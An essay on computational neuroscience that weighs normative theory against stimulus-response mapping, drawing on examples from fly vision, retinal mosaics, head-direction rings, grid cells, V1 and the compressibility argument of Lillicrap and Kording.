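Levenstein and colleagues also give tuning curves a more important role than the comparison with feathers suggests. A mechanistic model needs descriptions of the parts and of what they produce together. A normative model derives what a system should do from a goal and some constraints, which researchers also have to describe. Levenstein and colleagues therefore call descriptive models, such as tuning curves, the foundation of the other two. They expect researchers to go back and forth between the three, whereas Krakauer and colleagues want most studies of neural implementation to wait for the behavioural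 work.

### Deriving a response curve from the scenery

Normative theories are the most direct test of whether theory adds anything, because a theorist can sometimes derive a tuning curve without recording from the cell. The best-known of these theories descend from Horace Barlow's proposal, around 1960, that sensory systems encode natural stimuli efficiently. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) points out that this makes the distribution of natural stimuli essential to understanding the system. One motive for the idea is that the brain seems unable to use all the information the senses collect. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, cites estimates that the receptors of the human eye gather more than five million bits per second, while tests of reading and visual perception suggest a capacity of 40 to 50.

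Simon Laughlin applied the idea to the large monopolar cells of the blowfly's compound eye. These cells respond to contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than its surroundings, as a fraction of the average brightness. A contrast of −1 is complete darkness. Like any neuron, each cell has a limited number of response levels that other cells can distinguish. If the cell is too sensitive, moderate contrasts drive it to its maximum, so it responds the same way to stronger ones. Its responses rarely reach the upper part of its range if it is not sensitive enough.

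Information theory quantifies this trade-off. The average information in a response is H = −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each response level. H is greatest when the cell uses all its levels equally often. With four levels, each used a quarter of the time, H is 2 bits. If the cell instead spends 70% of its time at one level and 10% at each of the others, H falls to about 1.36 bits.

The response curve follows from this requirement. Let R be the cell's maximum response and p(c) the probability density of contrast c in the fly's surroundings. If responses are to spread evenly between 0 and R, the probability of a response in a small interval dr must be dr/R. The contrasts that produce those responses occur with probability p(c)·dc. The two probabilities describe the same events, so dr/R = p(c)·dc. Adding up from the lowest possible contrast gives

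r(c) = R · ∫₋₁ᶜ p(c′) dc′

The integral is the cumulative distribution, the share of natural contrasts below c. If 80% of natural contrasts fall below some value, the response at that value should be 80% of the maximum, so that those contrasts take up 80% of the response range. If the next 10% of contrasts lie close together just above that value, the response should rise steeply to 90% there. The cell should therefore be most sensitive to the most common contrasts and almost insensitive to very rare ones.

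To test this, Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, had to measure natural scenes as well as the fly's cells. He scanned dry woodland and lakeside vegetation horizontally, recorded how often each contrast occurred, and computed the cumulative distribution. Then he let the cells adapt to a steady light, suddenly raised or lowered it, and measured their responses. The average responses lay close to the predicted curve. Laughlin wrote that the response "approximates to" the cumulative distribution, and Atick judged the agreement very good.

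An S-shaped formula with a couple of free parameters would probably have fitted those points as well. But its shape would have come from the cell's responses, whereas Laughlin derived his curve from the vegetation. Nobody looking only at a graph of response against contrast would have had reason to scan a lakeside. His account also implies that the curve should change when the distribution of inputs does. Experimenters later found this in a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly. Its response curve stretches or shrinks with the spread of velocities in the stimulus, by the amount that transmits the most information.

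The derivation ignores noise, which is reasonable in bright light but not at dusk. It also leaves out the synapses that give the cell its curve, so it would not satisfy the mechanists. And a match does not prove that efficiency is the reason for the curve, since a cell's responses might level off at both ends for purely chemical reasons. But one would still have to explain why they level off at the contrasts that are rare in woodland.

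### Two grids in the retina

A bolder prediction concerned the layout of cells in the retina. ON cells signal increases in light, and OFF cells signal decreases. The receptive fields of each type tile the visual field with little overlap, forming a mosaic. Until recently, few people had asked how the two mosaics line up. Their receptive field centres might coincide more often than by chance, less often, or be positioned independently. Most anatomical studies suggested they were independent.

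In 2021 a group that included Greg Field and John Pearson at Duke University calculated which layout of ON and OFF receptive fields would transmit the most information about natural scenes. In their model the best layout was anti-aligned, with the centres of ON and OFF fields further apart than chance would place them. They then examined recordings from rat and primate retinas and found this layout in pairs of mosaics that responded to similar visual features. Their paper presents the calculation before the measurement, and the result disagreed with most of the anatomical evidence.

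A follow-up study explained the result and also made it look less risky. Jun, Field and Pearson (2021), in *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*, trained a hundred model cells on small patches of natural photographs. The training maximised the information the firing rates carried about the patches while holding each cell's average rate fixed, to represent the energy that spikes use. The model had noise in its inputs and outputs. The best ON and OFF mosaics lined up when there was little output noise, but the model switched to the anti-aligned layout with more noise.

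The reason is the cells' thresholds. When outputs are noisy, the best threshold is high, so that a cell spikes only for strong signals. Neighbouring ON and OFF cells are then rarely active together, so they seldom duplicate each other's information and can spread out to sample different points. When thresholds are low, neighbours often fire together. An ON and an OFF cell centred on the same point avoid this, because light there cannot be brighter and darker than usual at once. Jun and colleagues could shift the point at which the model switched by adding or removing patches of extreme brightness or contrast, since these also affect the best threshold.

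They conclude that the retina is suited to dim or low-contrast conditions, where signals are weak relative to noise. The conclusion is plausible, but both aligned and anti-aligned mosaics occur in the model at noise levels they consider physiologically realistic. If the recordings had shown aligned mosaics, someone could have concluded that the retina is suited to bright light. Measuring the noise in a particular pair of cell types and predicting their layout from it would be a stronger test of the theory. Anti-alignment also adds only about 4% to the information transmitted, compared with about 20% for the surround of the receptive field.

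Efficient coding has had other successes and some clear failures. Natural scenes have a different structure on the ground and in the sky, so Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* that receptive fields should change shape across the retina. Their recordings from mice matched the prediction, and the surrounds of cells that view the horizon were markedly asymmetric. But the theory in its simple form also implies that ganglion cells should remove redundancy from natural scenes. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) instead found strong shared responses in marmoset retinas to videos that moved photographs along the paths of real marmoset eye movements. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* found that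 natural stimuli strengthened the surrounds of primate ganglion cells, as the theory predicts, but that this did little to remove the correlations in three of the four cell types.

These failures support part of the case for theory, since nobody could have recognised them as failures without a prediction. They also make it doubtful that efficiency is the retina's only purpose. Some ganglion cells may fire together because they signal a feature the animal needs.

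### What the ring added to head-direction tuning

Some neurons in a rat's brain fire when its head points in a particular direction, wherever it is in the room. Each has a bell-shaped tuning curve centered on its own preferred direction, and together they cover all directions. They keep working for a while in the dark, when the rat can sense how fast it is turning but cannot see which way it faces. In the mid-1990s several theorists, including Skaggs and colleagues, and Redish, Elga and Touretzky, worked out what kind of circuit could do this.

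Their models place the cells on an imaginary ring in order of preferred heading. Cells with similar headings excite each other, and cells with different headings inhibit each other. In a simple version, the firing rate r of cell i obeys

τ·drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + F(Σⱼ w(θᵢ − θⱼ)·rⱼ + Iᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the cell's preferred heading, Iᵢ its input from outside the ring, τ a time constant and F a function that keeps firing rates from going negative. The connection strength w is positive when two headings are close and negative when they are far apart. With suitable strengths, activity gathers into a single bump, whose cells sustain one another and silence the rest. Because w depends only on the difference between two headings, a bump at 200° is as stable as one at 90°. When the outside input stops, the bump stays where it is, so the ring stores the last heading.

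To make the bump move when the animal turns, the theorists added two further sets of cells, one for left turns and one for right. A left-turn cell fires only when the bump is at its heading *and* the animal is turning left, and it excites the ring cell slightly further to the left. Suppose the ring has 36 cells, 10° apart, with angles increasing to the left. The bump is at 90° and the rat starts to turn left. The left-turn cell for 90° excites the ring cell for 100°, and as activity builds up there, inhibition silences the cells on the far side of the bump. The bump slides to 100°, where the next left-turn cell takes over. A faster turn makes these cells fire more and moves the bump faster. The circuit therefore integrates turning speed to get direction, and the bump's position is a running total of the animal's turns.

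The tuning curves contain none of this. In a lit room, the same curves could come from a circuit in which each cell responded to a particular view and had no connections with the others. The ring theory makes predictions that could distinguish the two circuits. If the theory is right, there should be only one bump, and it should survive in darkness. Some cells should respond jointly to heading and turning, and their connections should be shifted to one side. If someone forces activity at a new place on the ring, the old bump should disappear.

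The clearest tests came from the fruit fly. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged neurons in the central brain of flies that walked on a ball in front of a virtual scene. They saw a single bump of activity move around a doughnut-shaped structure as the fly turned. The bump kept tracking the fly's heading in the dark, though less accurately, and it persisted when the fly stood still. In 2017 Kim and colleagues used light to switch on neurons elsewhere in the structure, and the original bump vanished, as mutual inhibition would predict. Other researchers found the cells that combine heading with turning, along with their shifted connections. The theory required only that the connections form a ring, but in the fly the structure itself is also ring-shaped.

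This is about as good a case for theory as neuroscience has, but it supports putting theory before the decisive experiments, not before the mapping. The theorists started from tuning curves that others had already recorded in rats. The decisive experiments also needed interventions, because recording the bump alone would not have shown that rival bumps suppress each other.

### Theories fitted afterwards

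If theorists can choose the goal and the constraints after seeing the data, they can derive almost anything. Levenstein and colleagues describe this danger in research on rats, which stay at reward sites longer than they should if they are maximising their food intake. Researchers could still treat the behaviour as optimal by assuming an extra, hidden penalty, but anyone could rescue any theory of this sort in the same way. The assumption became credible only when further behavioural and neural experiments linked the penalty to something like regret at leaving an option.

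Theorists have argued about the same problem in grid cells for years. A grid cell is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fires whenever the animal crosses any point in a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells form groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. Most researchers think the cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In mice, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired this ability.

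Several teams tried to derive the hexagons by training artificial networks to navigate. Sorscher and colleagues trained networks to track position and reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire at a single location, and units with hexagonal firing patterns appeared. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete replied that such results depended more on implementation choices made after the fact than on the task. Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and two more papers responded to it.

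One disputed choice was the shape of the firing fields in the simulated place cells, which served as the network's training targets. Real place cells have roughly Gaussian firing fields. Sorscher and colleagues used a difference of Gaussians, the form Rodieck gave to retinal receptive fields. A single Gaussian varies mostly at broad spatial scales and less at finer ones. Subtracting a broader Gaussian cancels much of the broad variation and leaves a peak at one intermediate scale. A network trained to reproduce such targets does best by representing that scale strongly, and because its firing rates cannot be negative, the most efficient pattern is a hexagonal lattice. The designers had therefore built a preferred spacing into the targets before training began. Many targets that are more realistic produce no grids.

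The critics also objected that grids appeared only for narrow ranges of parameters. This is less damaging, because the brain might use those values. The shape assumed for the place cells' responses is a bigger problem, because recordings from real neurons are evidence against it.

Some theories in this dispute fit the data better than others. Theories that require only an accurate and economical code for position usually predict place cells. Adding something that favours one spatial scale can produce hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated by about 30°, which real modules do not show. The orientations line up when the theories also require path integration, so that the current activity and the next movement together determine the next activity. If all the cells in a module share one lattice, a step north always passes activity from a given cell to the same neighbour, wherever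 the animal is. The shared lattice is a defect in a pure position code, because wherever one cell's firing pattern repeats, the whole module's activity repeats too and cannot distinguish those places. The alignment of real modules is therefore evidence for path integration over efficiency alone.

Even the better theories are incomplete. No normative model yet accounts for both the existence of several modules and the cells that combine grid firing with head direction. Some trained networks also track position using cells with striped firing patterns, and still do so after researchers remove their grid units. In rats, by contrast, connections estimated from spike timing match the shifted pattern of a two-dimensional version of the ring. So a network can have roughly the right goal and tuning curves and still track position differently from the brain.

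Theorists made one prediction about grid cells before there were any data on them to fit. In 1997 Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton extended the ring model to two dimensions. To cover unlimited space with a finite set of cells, they let the map repeat, so that each cell would fire at regularly spaced places. Experimenters found cells that did this in 2005. The model had predicted a square lattice, but recordings showed that the real one was hexagonal.

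## The case that mapping leads to explanation

Defenders of mapping think recordings often reveal facts that no theorist had guessed, such as the hexagonal lattice of grid cells. They argue that controlling the stimulus reveals something about causes, even when the mechanism is unknown, and that the resulting mapping rules out every mechanism that fails to reproduce it. They also point to famous cases in which researchers started with a mapping and reached an explanation that largely held up.

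### What controlling the stimulus shows

James Woodward, whose view of explanation the mechanists accept, holds that an explanation shows how an outcome would have changed under an intervention. An intervention changes one variable and can affect the outcome only through that variable. A barometer reading doesn't explain the weather in this sense, because moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. A tuning curve does explain a cell's firing rate, because it shows how the rate changes when the experimenter turns the bar. Turning it from 90° to 110° lowers the example V1 cell's rate from 45 to 29 spikes per second. If someone asks why the cell fired at 29, "the bar was at 110° instead of 90°" is a true and causally informative answer.

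This explanation is shallow because it covers changes to the bar but not to the circuit. It is also easy to get, since the treadmill experiment on heart cells gives the same kind of causal knowledge.

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal claims stimulus-response data support. They wrote their rules for brain imaging, but the rules apply equally to firing rates. Like Woodward, they define causes by intervention. If a stimulus and a cell's firing rate are correlated, then the stimulus affects the cell, the cell affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Choosing the stimuli at random rules out the last two possibilities, so if the average rate then varies with the stimulus, the stimulus affects the cell. If the rate does not vary, the stimulus has no effect on it, unless two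 influences happen to cancel.

In a follow-up, *The right tool for the right question*, Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017) illustrate this with an invented brain whose causal connections they specified. Increasing an image's brightness by one unit changes the activity of four areas by 1, −2, 1 and 2 units. With unlimited data, an encoding model recovers all four numbers. But each number is the total effect over every route from the image to that area, and the model does not separate the routes.

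Decoders do worse. A decoder fitted to the same four areas gives them weights of ½, 0, 0 and 0, as if brightness affected only the first. If nobody records the first area, the other weights become −1/7, −1/7 and 1/7, and a researcher might conclude that brightness suppresses the third area when it excites it. This happens because a decoder uses whatever improves its estimate. Suppose one cell's activity is the sum of a visual signal and the animal's arousal, and a second cell's activity reflects arousal alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the visual signal exactly, so the best decoder gives the second cell a weight of −1, even though the stimulus doesn't affect that cell.

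None of these models shows how a cell affects anything else. In their other example, Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup invented four brain areas whose true effects on performance in a movement task are 1, −1, 1 and 0. Fitting each area's activity to performance gives coefficients of −1/5, −4/5, 4/5 and −12/5. The area with no effect gets the coefficient of largest magnitude, and the first area gets a negative coefficient even though it improves performance. The experimenter cannot fix this by randomising, because she can set a stimulus but not a response. The same problem applies to the motor cortex cell whose firing follows a cosine of reach direction. Its curve looks much like an orientation curve, but it does not show that the cell helps move the arm.

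Researchers can learn a little more by combining the two kinds of model. If an area's activity varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to a decoder that already uses activity from the other areas, the stimulus affects it only through those areas. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to electrical recordings from the scalps of 18 people who were following on-screen instructions to rest or to plan a reach. Rhythms in two higher areas, the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, changed with the instruction, but apparently only because activity elsewhere had changed first. The researchers learned this modest fact about how the areas are organised without intervening inside the head.

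### Ruling mechanisms out

A mapping also limits what the mechanism could be. The thalamic cells that supply V1 have round receptive fields and respond about equally to bars at every angle. The example V1 cell's tuning curve therefore rules out that the cell simply relays one of these inputs or adds up inputs from a round patch, because neither arrangement would favour 90° over 110°. Every later account of V1, including the one based on Gabor's theorem, has had to meet the same constraint by producing orientation tuning.

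How many algorithms a mapping can rule out depends on where in the system the responses are measured. To explain insect behaviour, theorists proposed algorithms for detecting the direction of visual motion, then refined them to match the responses of neurons downstream of those that compute direction. According to *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* (2019), those data left the algorithm under-constrained, and recordings from the neurons that compute direction eliminated many alternatives. Such recordings can only eliminate algorithms that someone has already proposed.

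### The edge of a slide

In early spring 1958, David Hubel drove to Baltimore to meet Torsten Wiesel and Stephen Kuffler. He had already developed a tungsten electrode for recording from single cells, as he recounts in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981). He and Wiesel began showing spots of light to cats while recording from their visual cortex. After a month they had made no progress, according to Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*.

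Then Hubel and Wiesel found a cell that responded weakly to a spot. When they changed the slide in the projector, the cell fired "like a machine gun", in Hubel's words. Putting the slide back did not repeat the effect. The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light* describes how they retraced their steps and found that the cell had responded to the faint shadow of the slide's edge. Wiesel, aged 97, told Nautilus that they then thought of changing the edge's orientation. They spent nine hours testing that one cell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *David H. Hubel dies at 87; Nobel winner unlocked secrets of sight* (2013).

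By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had an explanation for what they called simple cells, the V1 cells with striped receptive fields. They proposed that each simple cell adds up inputs from thalamic cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row, which would make it selective for orientation even though none of its inputs are. Suppose five ON-centre thalamic cells have centres in a vertical line. Each contributes 10 units of drive when light covers its centre, and the simple cell fires only if the total exceeds 30. A vertical bar covers all five centres and gives 50 units, so the cell fires. A horizontal bar covers only one and gives 10, so the cell does not fire.

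The hypothesis predicts which thalamic cells should connect to which simple cells. Alonso, Usrey and Reid tested this in *Rules of Connectivity between Geniculate Cells and Simple Cells* by recording from both types of cell at once in anaesthetised cats. If a thalamic cell excites a cortical cell directly, extra cortical spikes appear two to four milliseconds after the thalamic ones. Two of the three researchers had already reported in 1995 that such connections were common when a thalamic cell's ON centre lay over a simple cell's ON stripe, or an OFF centre over an OFF stripe, and almost absent otherwise.

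The later study, published in 2001, covered 221 pairs with overlapping receptive fields and found that only 33% were connected. A connection was most likely when the centre of the thalamic cell's receptive field sat near the middle of a strong stripe of the same type, and even more likely when the two cells also responded with similar timing. When the centre lay over a weak stripe, only four of 11 pairs were connected. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's further suggestion that the faintest stripes come from the surrounds of thalamic receptive fields rather than their centres.

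Alonso and colleagues also estimated that about 30 thalamic cells connect to one simple cell. About six thalamic centres would cover the simple cell's receptive field, about 15 thalamic cells respond to each point, and a third of those connect to the simple cell (6 × 15 × ⅓ = 30). Most of a simple cell's excitatory input comes from other cortical cells, however, and inhibition also shapes its responses. Still, when David Ferster and colleagues suppressed activity in the cortex, the remaining thalamic input was already tuned to orientation. Hubel and Wiesel's hypothesis seems to be right about where the selectivity begins, but it does not fully explain the response.

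### A motion detector inferred from a beetle

Many insects turn to follow a moving scene, which keeps them on course when something pushes them sideways. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt studied this response in the beetle *Chlorophanus viridis* by showing it patterns of light and recording which way it turned as it walked. In 1956, without having recorded from any neurons, they published an algorithm that reproduced the turns. The review *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology* still counts it among the best models of how insects detect the direction of motion.

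The decisive stimuli were changes in brightness at two neighbouring points, one shortly after the other. If both points brightened or both darkened, the beetle turned in the direction of the sequence. If one brightened and the other darkened, it turned the other way. These responses follow the rule for multiplying signs, in which like signs give a positive and unlike signs give a negative. Hassenstein and Reichardt inferred that the beetle's nervous system multiplies the two signals. *From Photons to Behaviors* describes the detector as having two mirror-image halves. Each half delays the signal from one facet of the eye and multiplies it by a less delayed signal from the neighbouring facet. The detector's output is the difference between the two products.

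Let A be a point on the left and B its neighbour on the right, and let the delay be 50 milliseconds. Treat each change in brightness as a brief pulse, +1 for brightening and −1 for darkening. A spot moving right brightens A at time 0 and B at 50 milliseconds. The rightward half holds A's pulse back until 50 milliseconds, when B's arrives, and the product is 1. The leftward half holds B's pulse back until 100 milliseconds, by which time A's is long gone, so its product is 0. The output is 1 − 0 = 1, a signal for rightward motion. Other sequences work the same way:

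| Stimulus | Rightward half | Leftward half | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brightens, then B brightens | 1 | 0 | 1 (right) |
| B brightens, then A brightens | 0 | 1 | −1 (left) |
| A and B brighten together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A darkens, then B darkens | 1 | 0 | 1 (right) |
| A brightens, then B darkens | −1 | 0 | −1 (left) |

The last row shows the beetle's wrong turn. The detector also measures speed poorly, because doubling the strength of both pulses quadruples the output even though the spot moves no faster.

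In fuller versions, the delay is a filter that smears each pulse over time, with a time constant τ. The detector responds most strongly to moving stripes when 1/(2πτ) stripes pass each second. This lets biologists estimate τ, an internal property of the insect, by watching it turn. *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips* (2026) applies the method to thrips, whose turning peaks at roughly 3.3 to 3.7 stripes a second. The formula gives a τ of about 43 to 48 milliseconds.

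### What the fly's neurons confirmed and corrected

For decades nobody knew which cells performed these steps. Researchers eventually found them in the fruit fly, where they can label, record from and genetically alter particular types of cell. The first direction-selective cells on the fly's visual pathway are the T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and the T5 cells, which respond to moving dark ones. The original detector handled both kinds of edge with one multiplication, so the discovery of separate cells corrected the model.

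Each T4 cell compares signals from neighbouring points, as Hassenstein and Reichardt had supposed, but it compares at least three in a row, not two. It also combines two methods of selecting a direction. In the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, each half amplifies the response to motion in its preferred direction. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed instead that, in the rabbit's retina, a delayed inhibitory signal cancels the response to motion in the opposite direction. *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (Haag, Arenz and colleagues, 2016) reports that T4 cells do both. The researchers used a telescope to stimulate single columns of the fly's visual system in sequence while recording from T4 cells, and found amplification in one part of the receptive field and cancellation in another.

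The wiring has the matching layout. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (2018) describes a T4 cell that prefers rightward motion. Mi9 cells contact the side of its dendrite that rightward motion reaches first, Mi1 and Tm3 cells contact the centre, and Mi4 cells contact the far side. In a T4 cell that prefers leftward motion, Mi9 and Mi4 swap places.

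This left open how a neuron multiplies. In *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) traced the multiplication to a release from inhibition. In darkness, Mi9 cells steadily release glutamate, which opens chloride channels in the T4 cell. Current leaks out through these channels, so excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 has little effect. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction silences Mi9 first. The channels close, and the excitation arrives while the cell is briefly less leaky.

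The arithmetic is close to multiplication. Groschner and colleagues calculated the T4 cell's voltage as an average of the levels at which each current stops, weighted by conductance:

V = Σ gE / Σ g

They measured E as −71 millivolts for the glutamate input and −21 for the excitatory one. If the background leak has a conductance of 1 and an E of −65, the glutamate input a conductance of 2, and the excitatory input a conductance of 1, then the cell would sit at −69 millivolts in darkness, when only glutamate and the leak act on it. Excitation alone would raise it by 12 millivolts, and silencing Mi9 alone would raise it by 4. Together they would raise it by 26, well above the sum of 16.

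The recordings were consistent with this. The T4 cell's electrical resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the response to a bright edge moving in the preferred direction, but not for other edges. Groschner and colleagues then used a genetic method to reduce the number of glutamate-gated channels. An edge moving 60° away from the preferred direction evoked 73% of the maximum response in normal cells and 90% in the altered cells, so the altered cells were more broadly tuned. Flies with this change in their T4 and T5 cells turned too strongly when bright edges moved, and could not keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

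So Hassenstein and Reichardt were right that the animal compares neighbouring points at different times and combines them by something like multiplication. They did not foresee the third input, the cancellation or the separate cells for light and dark, and they could not have discovered the glutamate channels from turning behaviour. The behaviour was also less simple than they thought. *Long-timescale anti-directional rotation in Drosophila optomotor behavior* (2023) reports that fruit flies shown slow, high-contrast patterns for several seconds can start turning against the motion. This reversal requires T4 and T5, but recordings from direction-selective cells further along the pathway did not account for it.

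### What the mapping contributed

Critics can reply that in both cases the explanation came from a hypothesis about mechanism. Hubel and Wiesel had to imagine the row of thalamic inputs, which an orientation curve doesn't show, and Hassenstein and Reichardt had to imagine the delays and the multiplication, which don't appear in a record of a beetle's turns. By Kaplan and Craver's requirement, both hypotheses became explanatory to the extent that other people matched their terms to cells and synapses. The critics are right about this, and it is a good reason not to call either mapping an explanation of how the response comes about.

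But the hypotheses needed the mappings. Until a cell responded to the moving edge of a slide, Hubel and Wiesel had no orientation selectivity to explain. Perhaps someone could have arrived at edges by reasoning about what vision is for, as Marr later did, but Marr already knew their results. Their hypothesis is also about mappings, specifically how the receptive fields of a cell's inputs are arranged within the cell's own receptive field. Nobody could have formulated it without measuring both kinds of field, and Alonso and colleagues had to measure both again to test it.

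Theory could have contributed more to the case of motion. Any device that signals direction needs at least two inputs, and it must treat them differently and combine them nonlinearly, because a device that only adds its inputs gives the same average output for both directions. An engineer could work this out without experiments on beetles. But Barlow and Levick's scheme meets these requirements too, so they could not have shown which scheme the fly uses. Researchers had to measure responses to find that it uses both.

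The history gives less support to mapping as a routine. Hubel and Wiesel found their effect because an edge appeared by accident in an experiment about spots, and a more careful experiment with spots would have missed it. They deserve credit for following it up, but thousands of tuning curves for variables chosen in advance might have taught them nothing comparable. These are also two of the field's most famous successes, and because nobody has counted the mappings that led nowhere, we can't judge the method's track record.

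### What V1 mapping left out

Researchers have mapped primary visual cortex (V1) so thoroughly that it is the best place to look for what mapping misses. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that about 85% of its function remained unexplained. Olshausen's slides for *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* show the calculation. Electrodes tend to miss neurons with small spikes, neurons that do not respond to the experimenter's stimuli and, above all, neurons that seldom fire. Allowing for overlap between these groups, he estimated generously that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of neurons. For those neurons, the standard models captured 30% to 40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two figures gives 12% to 16% explained, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

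The estimate depends heavily on its first factor, which assumes that the models capture nothing about the unsampled cells. If those cells behave like the sampled ones, the unexplained share falls to between 60% and 70%. Olshausen calls the remainder "not understood", but the estimate measures prediction. Prediction has improved since then. Du and colleagues' network scored 73%, but that score covers only about half of the recorded neurons, so by Olshausen's arithmetic it would amount to about 36% of mouse V1. The comparison is rough because the species and stimuli were different, but it suggests that the sampling problem remains.

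Olshausen also criticizes the choice of stimuli. Experimenters used bars, spots and gratings because they were easy to control, then sorted cells into types that may partly reflect those choices. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) supports this criticism, noting that single V1 neurons respond very selectively to particular natural images in ways that their responses to gratings would not reveal. Olshausen also cites evidence that the thalamus supplies less than 5% of the excitatory input to the cortical layer that receives its signals, and that thalamic input accounts for less than 35% of a V1 neuron's response. A receptive field measured one cell at a time therefore combines the effects of thalamic input with those of the surrounding cortex.

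His remedies favour neither side. He asks for natural scenes and for simultaneous recordings from large populations, which would mean more mapping and better mapping. He also wants theories that start from the problem vision has to solve, because the world consists of surfaces and not of bars and gratings. Decades of orientation curves had not settled what V1 does with its orientation-selective cells, and the question was still open enough in 2026 to be the title of a review, Zhaoping's *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?*

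## Whether understanding needs a description people can grasp

Neuroscientists may still be asking what V1 does because nobody has found the right description of it, or because no accurate description is short enough for a person to grasp. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suspect that something like the second explanation is true of much of the brain, and they advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns instead of what it has learned.

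### The argument from compression

Lillicrap and Kording's main example is the artificial neural network. In fewer than 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies an architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), an objective (the score that training should improve) and a learning rule (how the connection strengths, or weights, change with experience). Students learn how such code works in an ordinary university course. Training then sets millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew could explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

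The argument starts from the premise that people understand only what they can describe compactly. Lillicrap and Kording base this premise on experience so far, and allow that humans or other intelligent beings might one day reason about systems with no short description. The premise is plausible for the kind of understanding that helps people build things. An engineer with a short recipe can change one ingredient and guess what will happen, which is hard with a list of a million weights.

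They then argue that a system which performs well in a complicated world may have no compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows an equivalent set of rules for Go, which has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, assuming roughly 800 moves with 100 options each. A large number of possible games is weak evidence that no short strategy exists. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from piles, the number of possible games has no limit, but a player can work out how to win with some short binary arithmetic. The better evidence is that people have long tried to reduce Go to instructional books, without much success.

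The point about Go should apply even more strongly to a brain, which can learn Go and much else. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know many things about each. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that computer scientists trying to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

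The last premise is that brains resemble trained networks in this respect. Experience changes synapses, so much of the information in a brain comes from the world and is as hard to compress as the world is. Anatomy and learning rules come from the genome, which contains at most six billion bits, much of it redundant or non-coding. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people can hope to understand the innate part. But the size of the genome doesn't show that this part is simple, because six billion bits is 750 megabytes, about 500 times an estimate they cite for what a person stores in learning a language. Their case for a simple innate part depends instead on the comparison with code.

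Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry effects of events from throughout the animal's life. They make an exception for simple problems, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. The head-direction ring and the fly's motion detector would presumably be exceptions too.

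The argument is weakest where it moves from what a system stores to how it works. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but it is easy to understand how one works because the procedure for finding a name is short. A brain might store millions of arbitrary facts and still use them through a procedure a person could learn. The argument succeeds only if the procedure is also incompressible, and facts about balloons do not show this.

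In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that no one familiar with the available methods would claim a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2. Researchers have since worked out some of the computations inside trained networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the opposite conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. Neither conjecture has been proved. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledged this, and noted that real brains might be modular, nearly linear or noisy in ways that make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

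### Better predictions and less understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, applies a similar worry to models of neurons. She borrows a test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who took it from the physicists Heisenberg and Feynman. By this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. A linear filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 passes, since anyone can see that it will not respond to an evenly lit wall.

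One of her two cases is the motor cortex, where engineers decode recorded activity to move a cursor or a robotic arm. In 1986 Georgopoulos and colleagues proposed the population vector method. It represents each cell as an arrow pointing in the cell's preferred direction of movement, with a length set by its firing rate, and adds the arrows to predict the movement. If a cell that prefers downward movement contributes 40 units and one that prefers leftward movement contributes 10, the prediction is downward and about 14° to the left. A person can see roughly where the combined arrow will point before calculating the angle. The method assumes that each cell's firing follows a cosine of direction and that the cells' preferences cover all directions evenly. Both assumptions are false, but the method worked well enough for engineers to use it for nearly three decades.

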